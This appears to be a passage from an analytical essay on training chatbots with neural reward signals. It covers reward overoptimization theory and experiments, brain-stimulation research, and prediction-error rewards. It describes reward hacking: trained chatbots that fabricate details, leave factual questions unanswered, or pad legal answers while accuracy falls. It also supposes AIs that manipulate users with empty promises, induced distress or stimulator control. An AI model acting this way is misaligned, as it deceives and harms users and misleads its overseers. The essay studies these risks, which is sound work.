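The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. So π\* is the best policy. Dividing its probability for one answer by its probability for another gives the ratio used earlier to compare a trigger output with a helpful answer. The paper *GARDO* (2025) derives the same ratio to explain why image generators exploit the rewards they are trained on.

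Suppose that the raters score all answers equally, and that the reference model produces a trigger once in a thousand tries. The trigger's neural signal is higher by Δ*B* than that of the other answers, which all have the same signal. The trigger's share of answers after optimization then depends on its advantage, αΔ*B*/β. An advantage of 5 raises that share from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent, and an advantage of 10 raises it to about 96 per cent. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, these advantages require a Δ*B* of 0.5 and 1. The figures are illustrations, since nobody knows what Δ*B* would be for a real chatbot.

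Rarity gives little protection at this optimum. A trigger that starts in one of every thousand answers appears in more than half of them once its advantage passes 6.9. For a trigger that starts at one in a million, the threshold is 13.8, so making a trigger a thousand times rarer only doubles the advantage it needs. Rarity helps more in practice, because a trigger must be sampled before training can reinforce it. A run that samples 300,000 answers would include the more common trigger about 300 times, even before training made it more frequent, and would probably never include the rarer one.

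A small KL divergence is not very reassuring either. The policy that gives the trigger 13 per cent of the time is only about 0.5 nats from the reference model, which is less than the limit for choosing the best of ten samples.

### Heavy-tailed error

The trigger in the table has a signal of 8. A signal with no effective ceiling could do worse, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty would still help then. Their answer depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how fast the probability of a score falls as the score rises. For a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, it falls at least exponentially fast. For a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly than any exponential:

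$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(M > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

The theorem applies when the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean. For any target score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy then beats the target on average while staying within the limit. If the true value is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the error, the signal can grow without limit while the true value ends up no better than the reference model's.

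The version for language models also requires that each new piece of text lead to exactly one next state and that the reward depend only on the finished text. RLHF meets both conditions, and RLHB would too if a model predicted the neural signal from the finished answer. The theorem does not require the error to be independent of the true value.

The proof uses a policy that makes enormous scores slightly more likely. If the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*², and the new policy raises it to 10/*t*, the average score rises by about 10 points or more. At *t* = 1,000, this means raising the chance from one in a million to 1 per cent, which gives a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.08 nats. At *t* = 1,000,000, the divergence for a similar gain is only about 0.00015 nats. Under an exponential distribution, where the chance of exceeding *t* is *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, it would be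 about 10 nats in either case.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it does not show that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow, so real improvement would be possible. They also tested two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the chatbot was so unlikely to write this string that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

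It is unclear which kind of tail a neural signal would have. The EEG decoder built by Zhang, Shen and colleagues returns a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the theorem does not apply to its output. The theorem might apply, at least approximately, if the developers used a raw amplitude, which a loose electrode could push far beyond its usual range. Capping the signal would rule out the catastrophic case, and so would some penalties. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme scores, prevents unlimited growth for a broad class of tails. But the trigger in the table caused harm with a signal of only 8, and a cap would have to be low enough that the trigger no longer scored higher than good answers.

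### What experiments have measured

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this effect in 2022. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized a chatbot against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

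The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the smaller model's score went on rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* for constants that differ between the two methods, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to its starting value at *d* = *a*/*b*, so the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits training methods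 without a separate reward model.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, and newer results are less uniform. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small open Qwen and Llama models against Qwen and Llama reward models, with a KL penalty throughout. By the end of training, between 41 and 66 per cent of the rise in the reward model's score had no matching rise in the gold score. But the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, and it never fell more than a tenth of a standard deviation below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty.

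Behaviour can change greatly even when the average score stays stable. Neither family of reward models checked facts, but they rewarded different things. Chatbots trained against the Llama reward models left 67 to 98 per cent of factual questions unanswered, up from 10 to 21 per cent before training, and often explained how to look the answer up instead. Chatbots trained against the Qwen reward models invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, up from an already high 83 to 95 per cent.

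Sycophancy did not increase. The reward models failed to penalize chatbots for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, but they didn't reward it either. Similarly, training on a neural signal would favour false reassurance if it produced a stronger decoder reading than true reassurance, but not if the two readings were equal.

Other recent results are closer to the classic curve or worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions, with real quality measured by whether its answers are correct. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. On a larger test of 320 questions, the full training run turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The recorded KL divergence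 at step 45 was only 0.007, but this may be an average per word fragment. If so, the divergence for a whole answer would be much larger.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much optimization a given amount of data can support. If *C* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL limit, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

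$$\sqrt{\min(\log C,\, K)}$$

Raising *K* much beyond log *C*, where *C* is the number of comparisons, risks overoptimization. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters, closely matched the predicted dependence on *C*. If the comparisons came from brain scans, paying for a million instead of a thousand would double log *C* but raise the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent.

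All of these experiments except the one on legal questions treat the gold model's labels as the truth. For neural reward, they are therefore evidence about the gap between predicted and real brain responses. Gao and colleagues warn that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In neural reward, the corresponding mismatch is between brain response and welfare, and even a perfect predictor of brain responses would not reduce it.

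### When a signal is safe to optimize

Even unlimited optimization can go well under some conditions. The simplest case is when value and error are jointly normal and the signal rises with value among ordinary outputs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this case without assuming that error is independent of value. Among the highest-scoring outputs, the signal no longer helps tell better from worse, but the expected value keeps rising, which they call benign.

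When value and error are jointly normal, optimizing the signal can lower value, but a routine test would expose the problem because the signal would also be negatively correlated with value among ordinary outputs. For example, suppose that value has variance 1, error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so error tends to be large where value is low. Each 4-point rise in the signal then comes with a 1-point fall in value, on average.

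If the true value and the error are not normally distributed, the result of optimization depends on the tails of their distributions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and the value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the value without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes evidence that optimization also remains useful when the value has a heavier tail than the error. When the error has the heavier tail, dependence between value and error can make the outcome much worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example with heavy-tailed error in which the largest errors occur where the value is lowest, and optimization drives the value to its minimum.

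Independence is a doubtful assumption for a neural signal. Donoso lists novelty, salience and effort among the variables that researchers would have to control for. If a decoder registers novelty as value, its error is systematic, because a chatbot can produce novelty whenever that raises its reward.

The other way to stay safe is to optimize less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect reward can improve on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe with the same reward. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. By the formula for π\*, keeping a one-in-a-thousand trigger below 1 per cent of answers requires its advantage to stay under about 2.3. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the trigger could beat other answers by no more than 0.23 on the neural signal.

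To set such a limit, developers need to know how rare the triggers are and how strongly the signal responds to them. They can measure the correlation between signal and value on ordinary outputs, but those outputs produce few or none of the extreme readings that training would favor.

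## What happens when the brain's reward circuits are stimulated directly?

Rats and people will work to receive an electric current in certain parts of the brain, even when it brings them nothing else. The experiments showing this are the best evidence for the argument's second premise, because the current produces the effects of a reward without any of their normal causes.

### Olds and Milner's lever

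James Olds and Peter Milner, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal, were stimulating rats' brains to study sleep when they happened to notice that one rat kept going back to the place where it had received the current. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) describes experiments in which rats could switch on the current themselves.

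They implanted electrodes in 15 rats, at sites that varied from animal to animal, and put each rat in a box with a lever. Pressing the lever sent a current of between 0.5 and 5 volts into the brain and had no other effect. Each day the rat had three hours with the current connected and then half an hour with it disconnected. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat responded at least once. If a rat had pressed the lever out of restlessness or curiosity, disconnecting the current would have made little difference. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes, gives the results by electrode site, including these:

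| Electrode site | Rats | Time spent responding, current on | Time spent responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

Stimulating the septal area, which lies in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus, had the strongest effect. The rat stimulated in the caudate was indifferent to the current, and the two stimulated in the medial geniculate avoided it, pressing the lever only when it delivered no current. All these rats had the same surgery, so the differences came from the electrode's position. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the two researchers thought the septal current might control behaviour more strongly than any reward previously used on animals.

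Four years later, Olds reported faster pedal pressing with electrodes at other brain sites in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958). The pedal in his new box lay in front of the only opening, so a rat that got no current stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, then at most about five times an hour. With a rewarding current, a rat pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour. Rates reached 5,000 an hour with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus and 7,000 an hour, almost two presses a second, at one site in the midbrain.

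Rewarding sites were also common. Of 76 electrodes that Olds and his colleagues placed to sample the midbrain and forebrain, 36 made rats seek the current and 11 made them avoid it.

Olds considered whether a rat in a small box might press the pedal compulsively rather than to get the current, so he had hungry rats run a maze with the pedal at the end. They learned the route almost as fast as rats running for food. The first run of each day is especially informative because the rats had felt no current since the day before. That run took more than 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth.

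### Did the rats starve themselves?

The drive for stimulation could be stronger than hunger. In another of Olds's experiments, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at another. Well-fed rats endured far more painful foot shocks for stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours endured for food. When Olds left rats with hypothalamic electrodes in the box for two days, they pressed until they were exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

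The well-known claim that such rats starve themselves to death depends on a particular set-up. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats only one hour a day to earn food by pressing a bar, then added a second bar that delivered brain stimulation during the same hour. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on the second bar that they lost weight, and some died. Rats with septal electrodes kept eating.

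The short feeding time matters because a rat that spent its hour on stimulation could not eat later. In a different experiment, a rat could stimulate itself around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute, or about 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. It must have eaten and drunk during the test to survive that long.

The electrode's position also affected whether a rat ever had enough stimulation. One of Olds's rats, with a septal electrode, pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for a full day. At other sites, hunger or sex hormones changed how much a rat pressed, as they change the appetite for ordinary rewards. The brain therefore has several reward systems that behave differently, and researchers who used "reward activity" as a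 training signal would have to know which one they were recording.

### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began stimulating patients' brains in 1950, before Olds and Milner's discovery. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reports about 100 patients over three decades. Heath and his colleagues first hoped to treat schizophrenia and later tried the method on other conditions.

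In 1963 his group published an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The paper *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes how the researchers classed the electrodes as rewarding or aversive and gave the man a lever and a button that activated them. They then varied the current and which electrode each control activated, as others had done with animals.

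Heath described two more patients that year. One, who had narcolepsy, said the septal button felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. He said he sometimes pressed it frantically to try to reach one, but he never did. The other, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button connected to the thalamus, although it was not the one he found most pleasant. When he pressed it, he felt he could almost recall a memory, which frustrated him.

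In the most notorious case, Heath tried to make a 24-year-old man, known as B-19, heterosexual. Heath stimulated the man's septal area, showed him pornography and arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute. When B-19 could operate the stimulator himself, he pressed the button between 900 and 1,500 times in a three-hour session. He protested when the researchers took it away and pleaded for a few more presses.

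American psychiatry classed homosexuality as a disorder at the time, as Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* notes. Even so, the treatment offered B-19 no benefit that could justify brain surgery. proto.life's *the shocking thing about the brain* (2018) reports that Heath also tested LSD and another drug on African-American prisoners without their knowledge, allegedly for the CIA. According to Baumeister, press coverage of the Tulane programme was mostly admiring for nearly twenty years, and sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, a medical review, reports that septal stimulation gave Heath's patients pleasure but did little for their illness, and that infections and seizures were common at first.

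Heath chose the patients, ran the sessions and decided what to quote, so his reports are better evidence of what the patients did than of what they felt.

### A woman who wore out her finger on the dial

In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman whose surgeons had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The stimulator also caused erotic sensations, which were strongest near its maximum setting. She came to use it all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to get more current.

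At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Her use of the device and her pleas to limit it are conflicting evidence about what was good for her. A system rewarded for her brain activity, or for how often she used the device, would not have taken those pleas into account.

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) uses an implanted device to deliver current continuously or on a schedule. Doctors use it to treat Parkinson's disease and some severe psychiatric illnesses. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, surgeons sometimes place the electrodes in or near the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Stimulation there can produce sudden happiness. In 2004, Michael Okun and colleagues reported that stimulating one side of a patient's brain made the patient smile on the opposite side of the face and feel euphoric. The current caused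 both the smile, which Hibbard's machine would have looked for, and the euphoria behind it.

*How Happy Is Too Happy?*, a 2012 paper by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. His doctors tested different settings on his brain stimulator while he rated his mood. At 4 volts he rated his happiness 10 out of 10. At 5 volts he called the feeling fantastic but a bit too much. They agreed on 3 volts, which relieved his symptoms and left him in a fairly normal mood. The next day he asked them to raise the voltage a little so that he could feel happier over the following weeks, and the neurologist refused.

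Unlike Olds's rats and Portenoy's patient, this patient could enjoy an extreme state, recognize that it was too much and settle for less. But he later asked for more stimulation, and the neurologist controlled the voltage. An AI in control of the voltage and rewarded for the man's happiness rating would have had no reason to refuse.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, argue that an animal pressing a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain shows that it wants the stimulation, not necessarily that it enjoys it. Early researchers assumed that an animal that works for the stimulation must enjoy it. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Olds and Milner with bringing pleasure into the brain.

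They distinguish "liking" from "wanting", using quotation marks to separate the terms from the everyday words. "Liking" is the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives. "Wanting" is an urge towards a reward, often set off by a cue such as the smell of food, and it can conflict with what the person consciously wants. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes their view that "wanting" depends on large and robust systems that include dopamine, a chemical messenger that also helps signal when a reward is better than expected. "Liking" depends on smaller, more fragile systems and does not require dopamine. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge suggests this is one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

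To test this, researchers need to measure the two separately. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do, and these expressions serve as the measure of "liking". The effort a rat will make for the food measures "wanting". Several experiments have changed one without the other:

- In 1989, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' reward systems. The rats stopped eating of their own accord, but their faces showed the usual reactions to sugar placed in their mouths.
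- In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated the hypothalamus of rats in a way that made them eat. The rats ate more, but their expressions gave no sign that the food tasted better, and they sometimes reacted to it with more disgust.
- In 2020, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge used light to stimulate part of the amygdala whenever rats touched a rod that gave them electric shocks. Some rats kept returning to the rod and touching it, although it hurt them.

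Olds had noticed a puzzle that fits the second result. The hypothalamic sites where stimulation made rats eat were usually also the ones they worked hardest to stimulate. According to the dominant theory of his day, reward was a reduction in drive, yet this stimulation seemed to reward the rats while making them hungrier. If the stimulation produces "wanting", it would draw the rat both to food and back to the lever.

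Increasing "liking" is harder. Berridge and his colleagues have found small hotspots, including one in the outer part of the nucleus accumbens and one in the ventral pallidum, where opioid-like drugs, but not dopamine, make rats show more pleasure at a sweet taste.

Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have used this distinction to reinterpret Heath's cases. They point out that Heath never quoted B-19 exclaiming that the current felt good. The stimulation made him want to press again and aroused him sexually, but it did not bring him to orgasm or leave him satisfied. They suggest the electrode may have made him want the next press intensely without giving him much pleasure.

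### Objections to this reading

B-19 is weak evidence that people can pursue stimulation they don't enjoy, because Heath reported that the man described pleasure, alertness and warmth. The absence of a direct quotation may only reflect how Heath wrote up his cases. The epileptic patient who kept pressing the frustrating button is better evidence. The German patient is a counterexample to the claim that reward electrodes always produce only desire, because he described his happiness while the current was on and rated it at the top of the scale.

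In the 1960s, J. Anthony Deutsch and C. I. Howarth proposed another explanation, that each burst of current both rewarded the animal and created a short-lived drive for the next burst. The animal would press rapidly while the drive lasted and lose interest once it faded. This would explain why rats often stop pressing soon after the lever stops delivering current, but it does not easily explain why rats in Olds's maze set off for the current a day after they had last felt it.

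The facial measure is also open to dispute. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren showed in 1978 that rats whose brainstem was surgically cut off from the rest of the brain still licked their lips at sugar and gaped at bitter tastes. Berridge treats these reactions as a measure of "liking" that forebrain circuits control in an intact animal, but they do not prove that the rat consciously feels anything.

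Dopamine may also contribute to some human pleasures. In 2019, Laura Ferreri and colleagues played music to 27 people after giving them a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it, and a placebo, each on a different day. Participants enjoyed the music more on the first drug and less on the second. Pleasure in music depends on anticipation, so it may be harder to separate from desire than a rat's reaction to sugar.

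The implications for neural reward signals depend partly on what counts as welfare. Hedonism holds that a person's welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. On that view, a current that causes real pleasure benefits the person while it lasts, though they may lose more pleasure later. A current that causes only "wanting" doesn't benefit them even if hedonism is true. So if a decoder mainly registers "wanting", its signal is a poor measure of welfare on almost any theory.

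### Recordings of craving

Other researchers have recorded from the human nucleus accumbens while people felt cravings. In *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating*, Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues (2022) implanted electrodes in two women, aged 45 and 56, who had severe obesity and binge eating disorder. Both had regained weight after stomach bypass surgery and often felt unable to stop eating.

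In the clinic, the researchers provoked a difficult mood in each woman and then served her a buffet of her favourite high-calorie foods. They measured slow electrical rhythms (2 to 8 cycles per second) in the accumbens during the two seconds before each bite. The power of these rhythms rose by 2.4 decibels in one woman (a factor of about 1.7) and 5.6 decibels in the other (a factor of about 3.6). Before bites of a standard meal, it rose by only 0.6 and 0.3 decibels.

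The women also marked episodes at home by swiping a magnet over the device. In the first woman's left accumbens, the slow rhythms were more than three times as strong before loss-of-control eating as when she was merely hungry. In the second woman's left accumbens, they were about twice as strong, but there was no significant difference on her right side.

The team then programmed the device to deliver a short burst of stimulation whenever it detected the pattern on both sides. After six months, the women reported 80 and 87 per cent fewer episodes of lost control and weighed 5.9 and 8.2 kilograms less. This is weak evidence for the treatment, because the study had only two patients and did not control for changes in diet or lifestyle. But it does show that stimulating the accumbens can have very different effects. Stimulation seemed to help these women resist a craving, whereas it produced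 euphoria in the German patient.

Choi, Nho and colleagues (2025), in *Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide*, followed a third patient from this line of research, who was taking tirzepatide, an obesity and diabetes drug that reduces appetite. *Central nervous system effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, a 2026 review, summarizes the case. Two other participants had stronger slow brain rhythms during severe preoccupation with food. In the patient on tirzepatide, this difference was absent in the second to fourth months after surgery, when she also had far fewer such episodes. Both the difference and the preoccupation returned in months five to seven, although she was on the maximum dose. ScienceAlert quotes the researchers' caution that the link "warrants more controlled investigation."

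Developers could understandably mistake this pattern for a sign of reward, since it appears when people are about to eat their favourite food and the accumbens belongs to one of the regions Donoso recommends. An assistant trained to raise it in these patients would do best by repeating what the clinic did, making them upset and then showing them the foods they could not resist. Offering a plain meal would bring almost no reward. Successful treatment would also score as a failure, because the pattern was missing during the tirzepatide patient's months of relief.

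The signal can also rise without craving. Shivacharan and colleagues found the same pattern at ordinary waking moments. The rhythms also occur in sleep, so the researchers allowed the device to stimulate only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. A system trained on the raw signal could therefore earn reward by making its user drowsy.

These recordings show only that the pattern and craving occur together, not that raising the pattern causes craving. They also come from implanted electrodes, which paid raters are unlikely to have. The problem would arise with a scalp headset only if software could estimate deep brain activity from its readings, as Donoso hopes.

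### How far the analogy reaches

The rat pressing the lever can be a model of either the AI or the user. As a model of the AI, it shows a learner finding a way to get reward without doing anything useful. The rat learns this through training, pressing the lever first by chance and then out of habit. But the experimenter had to build the lever and put it within reach, whereas a chatbot that can only write text has no comparable access to its own reward code.

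If the rat is taken as a model of the user, the electrode experiments show what could happen to a person when someone else tries to maximize their reward activity. Implanted stimulators now exist for patients, and an AI that controlled one could do to the patient roughly what the electrode did to the rat. Most users have no implant, so a chatbot can reach their brains only through their eyes and ears, and the electrode experiments do not test that route.

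An electrode also has advantages that a message lacks. Olds estimated that his current excited cells at least half a millimetre from the tip, all at once and 60 times a second. The current did this whether or not the rat was paying attention. At one site, a rat responded at the same rate to any current between 10 and 150 microamperes, day after day for eight months. A joke, by contrast, has to be understood before it has any effect, and it is less funny the second time. These experiments provide no evidence that pictures, sounds or text can produce activity as strong or as lasting as the electrodes did.

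A trigger output would not need to be that strong, however. When the KL penalty is weak, even a rare answer can come to dominate the model's outputs if it scores modestly higher on the neural signal. Training compares one piece of text with another, so a cliffhanger only has to excite the measured response somewhat more than a plain answer does.

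## Why would surprise, novelty and arousal earn a high reward?

Many dopamine neurons respond to a reward only to the extent that it differs from what the animal expected. If a neural reward signal behaves the same way, an AI could raise the signal by surprising people, whether or not the surprise benefits them. How much the AI could gain depends on which part of the response developers record, how they add it up, and whether their instruments can distinguish value from arousal.

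### Reward prediction error

In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaque monkeys. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded neurons fired more when the monkey received an unexpected reward or saw a cue that predicted a reward. The same neurons fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and their firing did not change when the reward came exactly as expected. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this pattern in 1997.

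This pattern closely matches the reward prediction error, a quantity that computer scientists had already used to train learning machines:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the situation at time *t*, *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward received then, and *V* is the total future reward the learner expects from a situation. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

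Suppose a monkey has learned that juice worth 10 follows a light, and set γ to 1 so there is no discounting. When the light comes on, *V* jumps from 0 to 10, so δ is +10 before the monkey tastes anything. When the juice arrives, *r* is 10 but *V* falls back to 0, so δ is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, δ is −10. Schultz's later review *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* reports that dopamine responses to such cues do not differ in kind from responses to the reward itself, though they shrink as the delay to the reward grows.

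Later experiments tested whether these signals cause learning. Once a rat knows that a tone predicts food, it normally learns nothing about a light added to the tone, because the food is no surprise. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

However, the theory no longer explains all the findings. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and many show no sign of prediction errors. Prediction errors are clearest in the neurons that project to the ventral striatum, one of the regions Donoso recommends recording. Even there, dopamine release rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The original theory did not predict this rise, but a small change to the theory can account for it.

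Other findings are harder to reconcile with the theory that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, and dopamine also contributes to learning when there is no reward. Some researchers therefore think that dopamine signals salience, meaning how much something stands out, or errors in predictions of every kind. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field to revise the theory substantially or abandon it. If dopamine signals salience or all prediction errors, it would be a worse reward for training AI than the original theory implies, because it could rise for events with no value to anyone.

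### Why adding up all the errors is mostly harmless

If the developers count every prediction error, positive and negative, the errors largely cancel, so an AI rewarded for them would gain little by manufacturing surprises. The derivation below illustrates this, assuming that the recording measures the prediction error δ exactly, which no real instrument does.

Suppose a session lasts from time 0 to time *T*. Multiply each error by γ<sup>*t*</sup> and add them up. Every expectation between the first and the last then appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and drops out:

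$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\delta_t \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^T V(s_T) \;-\; V(s_0)$$

The first term on the right is the discounted reward that the person received during the session. The second is the future reward they expect when the session ends, and the third is the future reward they expected when it began. If the person's expectations are fixed and accurate, the AI cannot change the third term, and it can raise the second only by making the person's future better. The AI then maximizes the sum by delivering as much reward as possible, both during the session and after it.

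If a chatbot raised someone's hopes in the middle of a session, it would earn a positive prediction error, but an equal negative error would cancel it (apart from discounting) when the hopes came to nothing. Surprise alone therefore earns nothing, although this does not make the objective safe, because *r* is only what the brain treats as reward. Three departures from these assumptions would let surprise earn a reward.

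### Ending on a promise

The second term rewards the AI for what the person expects when the recording stops. If the expectation is false, the disappointment comes later and nobody measures it.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a job interview and expects an answer worth 5. One answer gives advice worth 8 and leaves nothing to look forward to, so its prediction errors add up to 8 + 0 − 5 = 3. Another gives advice worth 4 and offers to reveal, in the next message, the one question that nobody prepares for. If the person then expects the next message to be worth 6, the errors add up to 4 + 6 − 5 = 5, and the second answer scores higher. If that question turns out to be worthless, a later error of −6 brings the second answer's true total down to −1.

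Users would stop believing the chatbot's promises after several proved empty, so empty promises would stop working on them. But a paid rater who reads only one answer never finds out whether the chatbot keeps its promise. Training on the rater's brain activity could therefore reinforce promises that users would learn to distrust.

### Counting only the good surprises

The cancellation also fails if the signal registers positive errors more strongly than negative ones, which could happen without the developers choosing it. In *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, Schultz points out that a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so dips have a narrower range than bursts. Researchers can recover the size of negative errors from how long the dips last, but a decoder that detects only peaks would miss these errors.

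In the extreme case where only positive prediction errors count, a gamble earns a reward for being uncertain. A certain payoff of 10 produces no error on delivery, because the person already expects it. An even chance of 20 or nothing has the same mean payoff, but it produces an error of +10 or −10. The −10 counts as zero, so the average reward is 5.

The announcement of each payoff also produces an error, because it raises the person's expectation from zero. The table includes it:

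| Payoff | Mean payoff | Mean sum of all errors | Mean positive error on delivery | Mean sum of positive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Even chance of 20 or nothing | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Even chance of 16 or nothing | 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| One chance in ten of 100 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 |

When all errors count, the sum equals the mean payoff. When only positive errors count, the AI earns more reward by giving the person an even chance of 16 or nothing than by giving them a certain 10, although the person gets less on average. The same is true of any even chance of a prize or nothing with a mean above about 6.7. Rare, large prizes, as in a lottery, would earn the AI the most.

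Even if an instrument recorded the dips at half their true size, the gamble for 20 would earn 2.5 more than the certain 10.

### Lowering expectations beforehand

The last term in the sum subtracts what the person expected at the start. An AI that could lower this expectation before the recording began would get credit for restoring it. For instance, an assistant might notify a user of a possible problem with their job application, then reveal in the recorded conversation that everything is fine.

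If developers counted only positive prediction errors, a chatbot could earn more reward by giving the user bad news and then relieving them within the same recorded session. Counting negative errors too would remove this gain, because the bad news would produce a negative error as large as the positive one from the later relief. A reliable chatbot would earn little reward for excellent help under either method, because its user already expects excellent help and so it produces hardly any error.

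### A model of momentary happiness

Expectations affect how people say they feel as well as how their neurons fire. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) scanned 26 people while they made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they moved a cursor to show how happy they were at that moment.

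They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but were no happier at the end. Average happiness went from 60 to 54 on a scale of 0 to 100, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The following model explained about 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's ratings (with λ in place of the original γ, to avoid confusion with discounting):

$$\text{Happiness}_t = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}\left(w_1\,\text{CR}_j + w_2\,\text{EV}_j + w_3\,\text{RPE}_j\right)$$

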